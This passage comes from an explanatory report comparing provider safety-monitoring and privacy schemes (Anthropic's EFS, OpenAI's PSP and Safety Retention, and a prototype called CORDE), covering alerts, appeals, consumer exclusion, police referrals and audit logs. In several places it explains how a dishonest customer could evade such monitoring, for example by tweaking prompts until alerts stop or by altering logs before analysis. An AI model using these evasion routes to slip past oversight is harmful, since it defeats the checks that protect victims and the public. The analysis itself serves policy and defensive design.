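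The prototype is poorly suited to pattern searches. It doesn't combine data from different users, so an agent couldn't link two accounts by comparing their conversations. Even a report that a user had asked nothing suspicious would count as information derived from that user's conversations and would need a log entry. At the measured speed of about 877 entries a second, the log could record a search of a million users in about 19 minutes. All of them could then see that the provider had searched their chats. This might discourage unnecessary searches, but it could also spread the chilling effect to people who would otherwise never have known about the search.

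### When the customer is the wrongdoer

EFS works best when the customer and the provider want the same thing. If a thief steals a bank's API key or an employee uses the bank's account to plan a fraud, the bank wants to know and can act quickly. Anthropic says that attackers have already misused enterprise customers' credentials and that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring.

If the customer is committing the fraud, sending it an alert warns it that it has been detected. For example, the Chinese studio that filled its dating apps with fake people ran its own software, so under EFS its managers would have received the alerts and could have adjusted their prompts until the alerts stopped. A dishonest customer that controls the storage might also delete or alter the logs before the software analyses them, unless Anthropic can check that they are complete.

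Anthropic reduces this risk by deciding which organisations are eligible. A bank like Wells Fargo is unlikely to be a front for a romance scam. But Anthropic is also working to support other companies' products that use Claude, and the more layers between Anthropic and the person typing, the less it knows about that person. For example, the virus-research platform described earlier reached Claude through a service with ZDR.

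PSP deals with a dishonest customer better, because OpenAI also receives a signal and can close the account. But OpenAI would learn very little about the victims from that signal. After the Chinese espionage campaign, Anthropic could notify the organisations under attack because its investigators had read the conversations. If OpenAI received only "cyberattack, high severity", it could stop the attacker using its model but wouldn't know whom to warn.

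Safety Retention would let OpenAI's staff read the customer's later flagged conversations. But OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, so a careful criminal could stop or switch providers before staff began reading. Safety Retention also can't recover old text that OpenAI never kept.

CORDE also warns suspects. If an investigating agent told the provider that a user seemed to be planning an arson, the user could read the same report as soon as the log recorded it. The provider could still call the police, but the user might read the report first and destroy evidence. Delaying the user's access would prevent this, but it would also let the provider keep a search secret during the delay.

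### Contesting a flag that the provider can't read

The customer can fairly easily correct a false flag under EFS, because its reviewers can read the conversation and dismiss the flag. But the employee who wrote the conversation may be worse off. Someone who used a work account to draft a violent chapter of a novel might rather have a stranger at Anthropic read it than a colleague. If the employer disciplines them, an appeal to Anthropic won't help, because the employer made the decision.

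Under PSP, OpenAI could restrict a customer's account because of a signal whose accuracy its staff can't check. The customer can look up the conversations in its own systems and share relevant information when it appeals. A software company could easily share conversations about a routine security test. A law firm might be unable to share a client's confidential documents, so the customers with the strongest reason to choose PSP may find it hardest to appeal. A guilty customer could share only the innocent parts.

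The provider will also find it harder to learn how often its flags are wrong. OpenAI could use a second model inside PSP to check its classifiers, as Anthropic did with Claude, but its staff couldn't read the cases where the model and the classifiers disagreed. OpenAI would have to rely on customers to report mistakes, and customers have little reason to report correct flags.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali lists appeals, incidents, software updates and the question of whom to trust among the challenges for systems like these. Tetali leads the team that builds OpenAI's privacy technology, so the company evidently doesn't regard these problems as solved.

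CORDE would help a wrongly flagged person contest the flag, because they could see exactly what the provider had received and why. If the report described a short story as a plan, they could point out the mistake. The provider could then have another agent read the whole conversation and report only whether it was fiction. This might not help if both agents used the same model, since the second could easily repeat the first one's error.

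### Why consumers are left out

PSP is for eligible business and API customers, and Axios reported that free and paid consumer ChatGPT users would keep their existing data settings. EFS is also only for organisations. Consumers, who have the most personal conversations, therefore still depend on the providers' ordinary rules about who may read those conversations.

Part of the reason is that a bank has a cloud account, staff who manage encryption keys, and a security team that can review alerts, while most consumers have none of these. EFS also sends flags to the customer, which for a consumer account would mean alerting the suspect. Large companies also have more bargaining power. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers about EFS, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the whole financial system.

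Police referrals are a harder problem. The woman arrested in Florida had typed a specific threat, which Anthropic's reviewers read before contacting the police. If they had received only a signal marked "violence, high severity", they would have had to report her based only on a classifier's score or do nothing. Reporting people on a score alone would send police to the homes of many more people who were writing fiction or joking.

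As a compromise, a system like CORDE could release only the few sentences that caused the alarm, so staff wouldn't have to read months of someone's private conversations. But short extracts can mislead, as the Brazilian farmer's lawyer argued about a referral that allegedly left out ChatGPT's replies. The reviewer would sometimes need to ask for more, and the log would record each request.

Consumers wouldn't need a cloud account to use CORDE, because the provider runs both the model and the log. Most people would never read their logs, but a provider that hid disclosures from a million users would still risk being caught by the few who did, or by software that checked the logs on users' behalf.

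### Access logs and audits where staff do read

Staff will probably keep reading at least some consumer conversations, so it matters who can check what they read. The log that Anthropic describes for covered models would make it risky for a reviewer to look up an ex-partner or a celebrity. Eligible organisations can also get audit logs of access to their data, but Anthropic doesn't promise consumers a similar record.

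An access log only helps if someone examines it and if it records the reason for each access. An entry showing only that a reviewer opened an account at 3:15 p.m. looks the same whether she was following a lead or being nosy. An auditor could compare the reasons with the flags and leads that supposedly prompted them. If the auditor checked 300 randomly chosen entries and found no unjustified access, the true share of unjustified accesses would be below 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three described earlier. The auditor could do most of this without reading the conversations.

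Even if reviewers can't change a log, the company that runs it may be able to. Engineers can make later changes detectable by linking the entries mathematically, so that altering an old entry changes the fingerprint of the whole log. But the company could still show the auditor one version and customers another. Shiina and colleagues explain that readers can catch this by comparing their copies or relying on independent witnesses. In CORDE, the sealed hardware performs this check.

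Outside audits are just as necessary when software does all the reading. A fingerprint proves which program is running, but someone still has to check that the program doesn't leak conversations. Every update produces a new fingerprint and could introduce a leak, so a service that changes every week needs repeated inspections. Auditors could concentrate on the parts that handle private text. Shiina and colleagues' automated checker took less than eight minutes to analyse the agent's code in those parts, including the libraries it uses, though people would still have to review the components the checker doesn't verify.
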